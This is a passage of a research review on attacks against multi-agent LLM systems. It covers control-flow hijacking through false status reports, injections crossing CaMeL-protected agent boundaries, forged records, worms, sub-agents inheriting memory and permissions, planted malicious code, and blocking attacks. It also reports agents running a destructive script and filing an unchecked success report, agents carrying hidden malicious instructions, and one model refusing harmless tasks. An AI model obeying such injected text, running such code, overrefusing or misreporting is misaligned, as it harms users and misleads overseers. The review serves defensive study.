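If an attack never succeeds in 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. With no successes in 60 runs, the bound is about 5%, and a bound below 1% takes 299 runs without a success. Triedman and colleagues ran each of six attack variants 10 times, so the 26% bound applies where one variant never succeeded and the 5% bound where none of the six did. The 5% bound is on the average success rate of those six variants, and a seventh wording could succeed much more often.

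The usual formula for error bars fails here because it relies on a normal approximation, which gives a margin of zero whenever every run has the same result, even after only ten runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on small tests of language models, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Wang's Wilson interval for no successes in 80 runs is 0% to 5%. For the 30 successes in 200 runs in the example, the 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 21%.

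*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful outputs are rare, the exact Clopper-Pearson method needs an extremely large sample to give a lower bound above zero on their probability. A test with no successful attacks therefore cannot show whether an attack is possible, though it can put an upper bound on how often the attack might succeed.

Small changes in task success are also hard to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, in which scores from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that researchers need about nine passes per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference, and 36 for a one-point difference. The 30-point fall in the example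 would be easy to detect, but a defence that lowers clean task success by two points could appear to have no effect on it in a single comparison.

### When the task still succeeds

Unchanged task success can mean that an attack failed, or that it succeeded without disturbing the user's work. In Wang's memory test, a compromised agent emailed the requested summary to the user's supervisor, then sent a second message to the attacker. A check on the summary alone would have recorded a success. An attacker who wants to steal data or keep access has good reason to let the task finish, because a failure might lead someone to investigate.

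In the invented example, the totals alone don't give the share of attacked runs that were both correct and free of the attacker's code. That share is between 45%, if all 30 runs with the marker were among the 120 successes, and 60%, if none were. The team has to compare the results run by run to find it. The totals do show that the attack caused damage even where its code never ran. Of the 80 attacked runs that failed, at least 50 had no marker, while only 20 of the 200 clean runs failed.

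Attacks that inflate resource use can have almost no visible effect on the answers. Zhou and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B had 98.1% task success on one benchmark without such an attack. Under attack, it both produced the intended waste and answered correctly on 96.2% of queries, while its average output grew from 260 tokens to 81,830. *Clawdrain* (2026), another study of these attacks, finds that evaluations rarely measure resource use separately from task completion and correctness.

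Logs of intermediate steps can expose many of these attacks. Of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 examined full execution records, 20 examined individual agents' messages or actions, and four examined only final outputs or overall outcomes. A full record does not necessarily show which events caused others, and only one of the 20 works that used full records explicitly mapped how each event depended on earlier ones.

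### The single-agent comparison

Researchers also need to find out whether an attack succeeded because the system used several agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction between agents can play, and each role requires its own comparison.

| Role of interaction | What it means | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The harm is much the same without the interaction | The same attack on one agent with matching tools, permissions and tasks |
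| Amplified | One agent can suffer the harm, but interaction makes it likelier, wider, longer-lasting or more severe | The same single-agent test, measuring the size of the harm as well as its frequency |
| Created by combination | The harm appears only when agents or steps come together | Each part alone, then all the parts together |
| Inherently collective | The harm concerns a relation between agents, such as collusion or a manipulated vote | The same group with that relation changed |

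Suppose the team in the example repeats its attack on a single agent. A rate close to 15% would suggest that the multi-agent system inherited the weakness, and a rate of 5% would suggest that interaction amplified it. A rate of 25% would mean that the multi-agent design gave some protection, perhaps because one agent's summary left out the hostile text. This comparison doesn't work for collusion, which needs at least two agents, so researchers have to keep the group and change something about it, such as which agents can exchange messages.

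Few studies make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues found 21 works on effects that a single agent could also show, but only six tested a single agent. The other 15 attacked a multi-agent system or compared several designs, which can show that an attack works but not whether a single agent would have been just as vulnerable. Another count covers 36 works on effects with no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of these varied the relation they studied. Some works appear in both counts.

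A fair comparison is difficult to arrange because splitting a job among agents usually changes the number of model calls, the text each model sees and the permissions each agent holds, and any of these changes could affect the result. Adding a missing comparison later requires knowing how the original system was built, but only 18 of the 44 works state exactly how many agents took part, and 12 give no information about the models.

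## Experiments in which outside content ends up being run

The Cornell study by Triedman and colleagues remains the central experiment on how outside text ends up being run as code. The researchers released it in March 2025 and published a revised version later that year at COLM, a language modelling conference.

### How a document changes the rest of a run

The trace of the sales summary is s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. If an attacker replaces the attachment d with a hostile version d′, which the file reader opens at step k, the run matches the harmless one until then because no component has read the attacker's words. The two runs can diverge from step k + 1, and the attack succeeds if the executor runs code from d′ at any of these later steps.

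A hijacked run uses connections that the developer created for legitimate work, so the graph of agents and connections, (A, C), does not change. Checking whether one agent may call another therefore does not detect the hijacking.

The hostile text is a false status report about a problem with the file. The reader faithfully passes it on. The orchestrator mistakes it for the reader's own account of a failed step and assigns another agent to work around the problem, which brings in the executor. The orchestrator wrongly assumes that a report under an agent's name describes something the agent observed.

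### What the Cornell experiments found

Triedman and colleagues tested systems built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used four models released in 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and delivered the attacks through inputs such as local files and web pages. They used the inert marker described earlier to tell which attacks had succeeded.

Besides the harmless tasks, the researchers used two baselines. In one, the user openly asked the system to run the malicious program. In the other, the hostile file or page contained a prompt injection, taken from earlier research, that told the model to drop its task and do something else.

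Triedman and colleagues report in their revised paper that web-based attacks on systems using GPT-4o got malicious code to run in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the code every time. If the lowest and highest rates each come from 60 runs, their 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 70% and 80% to 95%, so the choice of orchestrator probably affected the success rate. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, though, because the runs share a handful of wordings.

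The first version of the paper reported average success rates of 45% to 64%. Some of those averages do not equal the means of its individual results, which is a reason to prefer the revised figures. Unlike the first range, the revised one covers a single model and a single type of input, so its higher numbers do not mean that the attack improved.

The older injections almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o also tended to refuse when a user asked outright for the malicious program, although systems built on it ran such a program in most of the web trials. A direct request gives one model both the program and its purpose. In the hijacked run, the orchestrator handles what looks like a file problem, and the executor cannot refuse.

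### Is this only a better prompt injection?

Triedman and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that hijacking works even on a system whose agents, taken one at a time, are "not susceptible" to prompt injection, whether it comes from the user or from outside material. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the attack less as a new category than as a variant of prompt injection that targets control flow.

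The experiment does not rule out this objection. "Not susceptible" here means not susceptible to the injections the researchers tried, which were generic texts from earlier work. These may have failed because they were poorly adapted to their target, whereas the false status report suits a system built to receive status reports. If so, the near-zero baseline shows little more than that wording matters. Only a matched single-agent comparison could show whether the wording or the multi-agent design explains the difference, and none of the Cornell baselines provides one.

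Trail of Bits' demonstrations do not settle the matter either. The company rebuilt the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit, with an orchestrator, a web agent and an agent that runs code. The hostile page induces the web agent itself to hand the job to the code agent. The outcome is the same as in the Cornell study, but here the web agent obeyed the page, so the attack is ordinary indirect prompt injection followed by a handoff to a second agent.

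Another of the company's demonstrations is harder to describe as an attack on a single agent. A web page causes the web agent to store a false preference in the user's name. When the agent later visits a different page that contains code, it acts on that preference and sends the code to be run. Someone who inspected only the second page would find the code that ran but not the instruction that led the agent to send it. The company gives no success rates for these demonstrations.

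Better evidence for the Cornell position came in October 2026 from an experiment in which every agent had its own strong protection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three GPT-5.2 agents and protected each with CaMeL, a defence that splits an agent between two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent will call. The other model reads outside material but cannot change that program.

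The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details over Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, but the instruction changed neither that agent's plan nor the orchestrator's. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planning model treated the planted instruction as trusted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. No code from the attacker ran, but the rest of the trace changed at the boundary between two agents that were each secure alone.

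The paper also offers a general argument. It defines control-flow integrity as the property that a system's sequence of tool calls stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. It then considers hierarchies in which a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools:

M = (A, H, T)

A is the set of agents, H is the tree of parent and child agents, and T is the set of tools. The claim is that a system M with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

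The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of work, namely fetching something and returning it, or fetching something and using the result in the next call. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, some user request will make it read the untrusted data and then write the child an instruction that depends on those data. If the agent has no child, it must have a parent, and some request will make the parent collect the agent's output and call the same agent again with an instruction based on it. In both cases, an agent bases its plan on untrusted data.

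This result concerns what some request could lead to and does not measure how often that happens. The standard is also so demanding that an orchestrator like Magentic-One's, which chooses the next agent after reading the last one's output, fails it even when no attacker is present.

Securing the agents individually still prevents some attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tried to use public data to make a database agent query a private table, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five failures alone would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, but the design gives a better reason for confidence, because the planning model never saw the hostile text.

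The attack therefore enters the system as a prompt injection, and the Cornell study does not prove that a single agent would have resisted an equally well-adapted attack. But the CaMeL experiment shows that a system can fail even after its developers have protected each agent separately, which is the part of the Cornell claim that matters in practice.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o is an old model as of late 2026, and newer ones resist explicit injected instructions much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted a single-agent benchmark to teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models without the CaMeL defense. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5.

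Low rates can have several causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate (2.1%), but it completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Fable 5 frequently refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, perhaps because it recognised the setting. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of the harmless tasks, so its rate of zero is more impressive. Even so, the paper warns against taking this as evidence of general immunity, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to their target. Large-scale tests with adaptive attacks have found some successes against every frontier model tested.

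These attacks also mostly tell a model what to do, whereas the Cornell attack worked by telling the system what had supposedly happened. Wang and Mannby (November 2026) tested something closer to the Cornell attack in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both can start sub-agents to take over part of a job, often on a cheaper model.

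The researchers gave each product 180 questions about invented facts and files containing the answers. They added forged records alongside the genuine ones. Each forgery had two detectable faults. Its date was earlier than that of the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a catalogue line found in every genuine record. The table shows how many of the 180 questions received the attacker's false answer under each arrangement.

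| Product and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Weak model reads alone | Strong model delegates to weak one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note by a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, note by a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

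In the top three rows, delegation to a weaker model caused errors that the strong model almost never made by itself. Delegation to an equally strong model did not, and neither did delegation when the store contained no forgery. The likely cause is that the strong model based its decision on the weaker model's careless reading of the evidence. Wang and Mannby could read 180 of the sub-agent's reports on the combined forgeries, and only 96 mentioned the missing catalogue information. When the strong model opened the files itself, it detected the missing information in all 180 runs.

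The last row limits the paper's broader claim that a system is as safe as its weakest agent. Codex accepted the correction notice 172 times out of 180 with no sub-agent involved, so the strong model did not protect the system there. The researchers also forced delegation by removing the file tools from Claude Code's orchestrator, so that it could not check the original, and by telling Codex to delegate. An orchestrator that is free to check the original itself may do better.

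Explicit instructions to the reader failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, while records that contained no request often succeeded. Triedman and colleagues had found the same contrast between older injections and false status reports, in models about two years older. In Wang and Mannby's tests, however, the harm was a wrong answer, and the attack did not work in a code repository, where the agents could easily check a claim against the files. Their study supports the part of the Cornell mechanism in which an orchestrator accepts a relayed falsehood, but it does not show that current coding agents would then run an attacker's program.

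### Spread from one agent to another

A hijacked run ends when the task ends, unless an agent copies the hostile text into its output. Morris II, an early demonstration named after a 1988 internet worm, used prompts that email assistants reproduced in their own output. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that malicious instructions could also spread through direct messages, from one compromised agent to every agent it communicated with.

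Those experiments took place in small or simulated settings. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a worm spreading over several hops in a production-scale ecosystem of long-running agents with broad privileges. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms that spread between different production frameworks without human action, through files that persist between sessions and that agents later reload. It finds that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one, because reading reactivates the instructions. Related work describes blockages that spread as each stalled agent stalls others.

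### What sub-agents inherit

In systems that start their own sub-agents, an injection can spread without any self-copying text, because the software copies it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines this in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent. When an OpenClaw agent starts a session-based sub-agent, which can hold a continuing conversation, the sub-agent receives its parent's full context. The sub-agent's memory is then a copy of its parent's, so a hostile instruction in the first agent's memory reaches every descendant created this way.

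The researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user mentioned a certain word, then had it start a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the sub-agent, it read out the file. The rule was harmless and came from the user, so the experiment shows that instructions can pass from the main agent to a sub-agent, but not how often a hostile web page could plant one. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker has already compromised one agent.

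In another demonstration, a sub-agent started for an unrelated purpose followed instructions to make a planted file executable, run it and set it to start at every login. The program ran again after a restart. OpenClaw did not intervene at any step. The researchers had enabled command-line access, a departure from their largely default set-up, and had disguised the file to avoid the model's own safeguards. The test is therefore evidence of missing limits in the framework, but it does not show whether the model would have run code it recognised as hostile.

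Inheritance also makes repair harder, because a sub-agent works from a copy made when it started. If someone later deletes the hostile instruction from the parent, the child still has it. Cai and colleagues derive this from their model of the system. Their experiment shows a narrower problem. A main agent recorded a shared file as safe while a sub-agent was changing its contents, and neither learned what the other had done.

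All the demonstrations also worked on models from five other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. This is consistent with the weakness being in the framework, but the paper gives no success rates, so we can't tell whether some models resisted more often. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were less exposed. Their sub-agents start from a short description of their role, so a hostile instruction reaches them only if the parent agent includes it. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands.

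Sub-agents can inherit permissions as well as memories. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Their experiments tested whether a boundary exists but did not measure how often attacks cross it. In a job like the sales summary, a sub-agent that only needs to read one file may therefore also have its parent's permission to run programs.

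*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which a sub-agent executed a destructive script from an add-on. A user asked an OpenClaw system to free disk space with the add-on, which was already installed. Its script offered a "safe mode" but contained destructive deletion commands. The orchestrator, running on Minimax-M3, read the add-on's description and listed its files without opening the script. It then gave the whole job to a sub-agent that the experimenters had labelled as a frontier model but that actually ran on a weaker one, Minimax-M2.5. The sub-agent read the script, ran it in the supposed safe mode and reported that it had recovered 476 MB. The orchestrator accepted the report without asking another agent to check it, and the deleted data was not restored. This was a single run, and the attacker did not need to hijack anything because the user had asked the system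 to run the add-on.

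## Experiments with malicious code planted in a team of coding agents

An attacker who can change programs inside a system does not have to persuade any agent to write malicious code. Only the team's checks on its own work can then stop the planted code from reaching the user. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) planted a malicious function in a coding agent's output and counted how often it survived those checks.

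### Three teams and two attackers

The researchers used AutoGen to build three designs that follow the steps of ordinary software development. In the simplest, a single coder reads a problem and writes a solution. In the second, the coder saves its program to a database, and a tester fetches it and runs it against tests the tester has written. If the program fails, the coder tries again, for up to three rounds. The third design adds a reviewer, which must approve the program before the tester receives it and can send it back for up to three rounds. The reviewer's instructions covered correctness but did not mention security.

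The attacker has full access to the coder's programs, perhaps as an insider or through a flaw in other software. An attacker with one-time access adds the malicious function to a single version of the program, while one with continued access adds it again each time the coder responds. The function was short, undisguised and meant to steal stored passwords.

Each team worked through HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python exercises, three times under each condition. The researchers repeated this with two small open models, Code Llama and Mistral, and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the averages for GPT-4.1-mini.

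| Team | Attack | Problems solved | Attack succeeded | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | None | 94.7% | – | 1.0 |
| Coder | One-time | 94.3% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Coder | Continued | 94.3% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Coder, tester | None | 95.9% | – | 2.1 |
| Coder, tester | One-time | 95.9% | 92.48% | 2.1 |
| Coder, tester | Continued | 97.2% | 100% | 2.1 |
| Coder, reviewer, tester | None | 95.3% | – | 3.2 |
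| Coder, reviewer, tester | One-time | 95.7% | 1.42% | 5.2 |
| Coder, reviewer, tester | Continued | 95.5% | 6.71% | 7.0 |

The 100% attack success rate against the lone coder follows from the design, because the attacker acts after the coder has finished and nobody checks the program afterwards. Accuracy stayed near 95% throughout, so monitoring task success alone would not have revealed the attacks.

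### Why the better coder kept the planted code

In the teams with a tester but no reviewer, the one-time injection survived in 24% of cases with Code Llama, 27% with Mistral and 92% with GPT-4.1-mini. Under the same attack, these teams solved 24%, 30% and 96% of the problems. The two sets of figures nearly match because the planted function does not change the program's answers, so the test results depend on the quality of the coder's own work. If the program passes, the team delivers it with the function still inside, but if it fails, the coder replaces it with a new version that does not contain the function.

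Bowers and colleagues appear to state the reverse, writing that the one-time attack succeeds only if the code fails the tester in the first round. Their call counts support the explanation given here. Calling each of two agents once for each of 164 problems takes 328 calls, and the GPT-4.1-mini team used 350. The extra 22 calls are enough for 11 more rounds of coding and testing, which is close to the number of programs that lost the function, about 12 per run.

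The tester therefore removed planted code only by accident. The small models had low attack success rates because they programmed badly, and an attacker with continued access still succeeded every time with all three models.

### What the reviewer achieved, and at what price

With GPT-4.1-mini, the reviewer made the attacks much less successful. The one-time attack succeeded in 7 of 492 attempts (164 problems, three times each) and the continued attack in 33. The small models' reviewers did little to stop the attacks. The continued attack succeeded about 95% of the time against both small models. The one-time attack succeeded only 20% to 22% of the time, again largely because the coders' programs often failed their tests.

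Without an attack, the GPT-4.1-mini team with a reviewer made 529 model calls, or 3.2 per problem. The one-time attack raised this to 847 calls, or 5.2 per problem. The coder and reviewer need about two extra calls to rewrite a rejected program and review it again, which matches the increase. Under continued attack, the team made 1,153 calls, or 7.0 per problem. Three rounds of coding and reviewing plus one test also take seven calls, which suggests that the reviewer rejected most programs in every round until it reached the limit.

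For this design, Bowers and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reviewer approved the code in the final round, which happened in 6.71% of cases. Under continued attack, every version of the program contains the malicious function, so the reviewer never sees a clean one. In the other 93% of cases, the team recognised that something was wrong but did not produce clean software. The 95.5% accuracy must therefore include many programs that the reviewer had rejected. A company that discarded rejected programs would have received very little usable work from this team, even though it made more than twice the normal number of calls. An attacker who only wanted to halt the work would have largely succeeded.

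### A security agent at the end

The researchers also added a security agent to the team of coder and tester. It checked only the final program, and only for security issues, which added one call per problem for a total of about 3.1. With GPT-4.1-mini, it caught every plain injection and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless programs. With Code Llama, it missed 63% of the injections and flagged 27% of the harmless programs. Misleading comments in the planted code raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini to 71.95%.

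Bowers and colleagues conclude that the security agent resists attacks better than the reviewer and costs less. The evidence for the lower cost is good, but the comparison of resistance is loose because the two agents were given different instructions and tested on different payloads. The program called the malicious function in the security agent's test, but apparently not in the main experiment. A reviewer told to look for security problems might have done just as well.

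The security agent inspects a program only after the tester has run it, so code planted before the test could do its damage on the test machine. In the design with a reviewer, inspection comes before the test.

The paper defines a successful attack as one in which the planted code is present in the output and runs in production. The experiments measured only whether the code was present or, when there was a reviewer, whether the reviewer approved it, so they don't show how often it would have done harm. The test problems also made the planted code easy to notice, because a HumanEval answer is a single function and an unrelated function that sends passwords to a stranger is conspicuous beside it. Bowers and colleagues had expected the reviewer to catch every planted function, and they note that hiding one is much easier in a project with thousands of lines. On the other hand, the two open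 models were small even for 2025, and larger ones may be better reviewers. In *CyberDual* (2026), which tests attacks on 14 real C and C++ libraries, current reviewing agents caught 85% to 91% of the valid attacks.

### When one member of the team makes mistakes

Planted code can do damage without being malicious. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in a team produce errors and measured how much worse the team's final answers became. They first released the study in 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, the following year.

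The researchers inserted faults in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's job description so that the agent still does its job but makes mistakes the other agents are unlikely to notice. AutoInject intercepts the agent's messages and replaces some of the lines with faulty ones. By default, it alters a fifth of the lines in every message. Only AutoInject gives precise control over the error rate. When the researchers used AutoTransform to ask for syntax errors in 20% of lines, the agents put them in 1.6% on average.

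The study covered six existing systems with three kinds of structure. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchical team, one agent is above the others, and the others may also talk among themselves. Scores fell by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones, across four kinds of task, two models and both ways of inserting faults. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller drop to the top agent, which sees several answers to the same question and so depends less on any one of them.

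Scores fell most on code, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 on mathematics and about 5 each on translation and on judging texts. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a translation with one bad sentence still gets most of the points.

The results for code follow a less regular pattern than the average over all tasks. The next table shows the share of HumanEval problems each system solved with GPT-3.5, before and after AutoInject put logical errors into one agent's work.

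| System | Structure | No faults | With faults | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2% | 40.9% | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2% | 29.3% | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2% | 34.8% | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2% | 53.7% | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

The flat teams did no better than the linear ones here. Most of the hierarchical advantage on code comes from MAD, in which two agents debate and a third judges. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost exactly as many points as MetaGPT, a linear one. With only two systems per structure, each with its own prompts and number of agents, the experiment cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from that of having a judge that compares two independent answers.

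Teams withstood the attack better than a lone agent, evidently because the uncorrupted members repaired part of the damage. A single GPT-3.5 agent's score on code fell from 58.4% to 15.2% when AutoInject altered its output, while the average score of the six teams fell from 64.7% to 39.2%.

The teams repaired much more of the damage when the faults were occasional. When AutoInject altered only one message in five, their average fell by four points, to 60.6%. Inserted errors sometimes improved the result. In one Camel run, a second agent noticed the inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also removed an older bug that neither agent had mentioned. The tester in the Bowers experiment removed planted code in the same way, since a rewrite can remove faults that nobody has identified.

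### Two repairs

Huang and colleagues then tried to make the weaker teams more robust in two ways. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's job description that lets the agent question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, looks for mistakes and corrects them.

| Self-collaboration on code | No faults | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
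| Neither repair | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both repairs | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Together, the two methods recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost to AutoTransform, or 96.4%. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of errors recovered, but it is the share of lost performance. The Challenger alone produced most of the recovery against both kinds of fault, although it only adds text to existing prompts. Most systems run all their agents on the same model, so the tester could probably have recognised many of the coder's mistakes from the start if its instructions had let it object.

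The experiment assumes that the Inspector is honest. But the Inspector is an attractive target, because it reads and rewrites every message and an attacker who controlled it could plant code anywhere in the team's work.

For some faults, a compiler is a better check than another agent. Self-collaboration runs its programs through an external compiler, and its score fell only from 76.2% to 75.6% when AutoInject inserted syntax errors instead of logical ones. However, a compiler would not catch a well-written malicious function.

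### Does hierarchy really help?

Later work casts doubt on the idea that hierarchical teams generally hold up better. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, cut short or corrupted messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs, on tasks that included repairing real software. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of these runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

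The two studies use the same labels for different designs, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The hierarchical team here has one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor has no second answer to compare. The flat team is a chain with one extra connection, which carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision. The researchers damaged the message on the main path and left the copy on the extra path intact. Almost all of the flat team's advantage came from faults at that handover. For faults at earlier stages, the three designs differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

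In both studies, teams recovered when the deciding agent had another source of information. Against planted code, a second copy of the coder's program helps if the attacker alters one message on its way to the reviewer, but not if the attacker alters the program before the copies are made, as in the Bowers experiment, because both copies then contain the malicious function. MAD's second debater would still help in that case, since it works out its own answer.

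In *MESA* (2026), attacks through one corrupted channel in a simulated customer service team succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain and about 10% when they formed a densely connected mesh. In a debate task, the rate reached only 7%. The paper's explanation is that the customer service agents each held different facts, whereas all the debaters could see the question. Its software engineering agents likewise shared the description of the function they had to write, so a reviewer can at least question code that nobody requested.

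Letting agents return work for revision also helps. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three systems and found that designs with such loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made straight-line workflows collapse. Stronger models did not make every system more robust. They were better at spotting errors of meaning but also followed corrupted instructions more closely.

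### When the agent itself is hostile

In the Bowers experiment, someone tampered with the work of an honest coder. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead gave some of the agents hidden malicious instructions, as might happen if a company buys an agent from an untrustworthy supplier. An ordinary user then asked for a harmless application. The researchers combined 40 such requests with 12 malicious behaviours, such as recording keystrokes, and ran all the systems on GPT-4o-mini.

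With the most effective choice of compromised agents, ChatDev produced working malicious software in 71% of cases, MetaGPT in 84% and AgentVerse in 45%. The applications were about as good as those from uncompromised teams. GPT-4o decided which programs were malicious and agreed with human judges about 86% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that AgentVerse resisted better because its agents discuss the work repeatedly, which stops any one of them from controlling a whole phase.

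The damage depended greatly on the compromised agent's role. In ChatDev, hostile testers were the most dangerous single group, and hostile design agents did almost no damage. ChatDev's programmer also works in the testing phase, so agents there can change the program as well as check it, and no other agent inspects it afterward. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, the coding agents were the most dangerous. Compromising every agent was never the most effective attack, apparently because the agents became more hesitant as malicious material accumulated.

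For ordinary errors, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that corrupting the agent that assigns the work did slightly more harm than corrupting the coder, by four points in Camel and nearly five in MetaGPT. With 164 problems, differences that small could be due to chance. But a plausible reason for the contrast is that a mistaken plan misleads every agent that follows it, while a request for hidden spyware has to pass through several agents before it becomes code.

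Safety instructions added to the user's request reduced the success rate of these attacks by 45 percentage points in ChatDev and 42 in AgentVerse, but by only 7 in MetaGPT.

### Insecure code without an attacker

Teams of coding agents also produce insecure programs when nobody is attacking them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related programming tasks. In 170 of 1,030 valid runs, the program passed its functional checks but had a confirmed security flaw. Most of the multi-agent cases involved a reviewer, which rarely flagged the problem. In one case, the planner left out the requirement to restrict which files a user could open, the coder followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the program because it did what the plan required.

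Every framework attempted the same tasks, so the rates are roughly 19% for the four multi-agent frameworks and 12% for the three single-agent ones. Much of the difference comes from flaws that the repair introduced, often in configuration files and other extras that single agents tend not to write.

The reviewers may have missed these flaws because they ran on the same model as the coders. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which otherwise argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, concedes that a model may fail to notice the kinds of flaws it tends to write. Bai and colleagues found that three or more frameworks made the same type of mistake on 26 of the tasks, which fits this explanation, although the tasks themselves could also have caused the shared mistakes. A function planted by an outsider does not come from the model's own habits, which may be one reason GPT-4.1-mini caught most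 of the planted functions even without instructions to look for them.

Combining agents with fixed rules may catch more kinds of fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system that writes its own analysis tools and passes each change through automated checks and a code review. Its developers planted 65 defects, including invented values and wrong results, and the checks and review together stopped 64 of them (95% confidence interval about 92% to nearly 100%). The defects were scientific errors of kinds the developers chose, so the rate could be much lower for code written by a determined attacker.

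## Experiments that block agents or exhaust their resources

An attack on availability can have four effects, although the user may notice only that the summary has not arrived. In a crash, the program that hosts the agents stops responding, often because it has run out of memory or disk space. A stuck agent keeps running but repeats itself, using up its turns in the conversation without advancing the task. A slow run ends with the right answer but delays the user and any job waiting for the same machine. An expensive run also ends with the right answer but uses up the money set aside for model calls. A slow run fails if it reaches a time limit, and an expensive one fails if the budget runs out.

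Several ordinary features of agent systems spread these effects. If a hostile attachment slows down the file reader in the sales example, the orchestrator may time out and retry the step, which repeats the delay. If the reader does answer, the handoff can pass the hostile text to the orchestrator and the coder, which then have to process it too. Other teams that share a disk, a model server or a spending limit with the first team may lose capacity without opening the file. Attackers can also slow down shared safety checkers, which delays every agent that waits for their approval.

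Research on these attacks began with single agents. *Breaking Agents*, a 2024 study, misled agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attacker who tampers with a model's training so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. A small Llama 2 model altered in this way wrote about 130 tokens for an ordinary request and 16,384 when the request contained the trigger. The paper also extends the attack to agents that use a Python interpreter, an operating system or a shopping site, to make them get stuck while using their tools. Later attackers did not need access to training and could use text that the agent reads while working.

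### Blocking that passes from agent to agent

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *CORBA* an attack that spreads from agent to agent and leaves them stuck. They released the paper in February 2025, and it appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. The figures below come from the first version.

The attack starts with a message that makes one agent produce a reply with the same effect as the message itself. The system returns the reply to that agent as part of the conversation, so the agent repeats it on its next turn. The system also delivers the reply to the agent's neighbours, which begin to repeat it too. The attack exploits the assumption that a message from another agent is a genuine contribution to the work.

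Zhou and colleagues define an agent a as blocked from time t₀ if it gives the blocking response R to the malicious prompt P at every later step:

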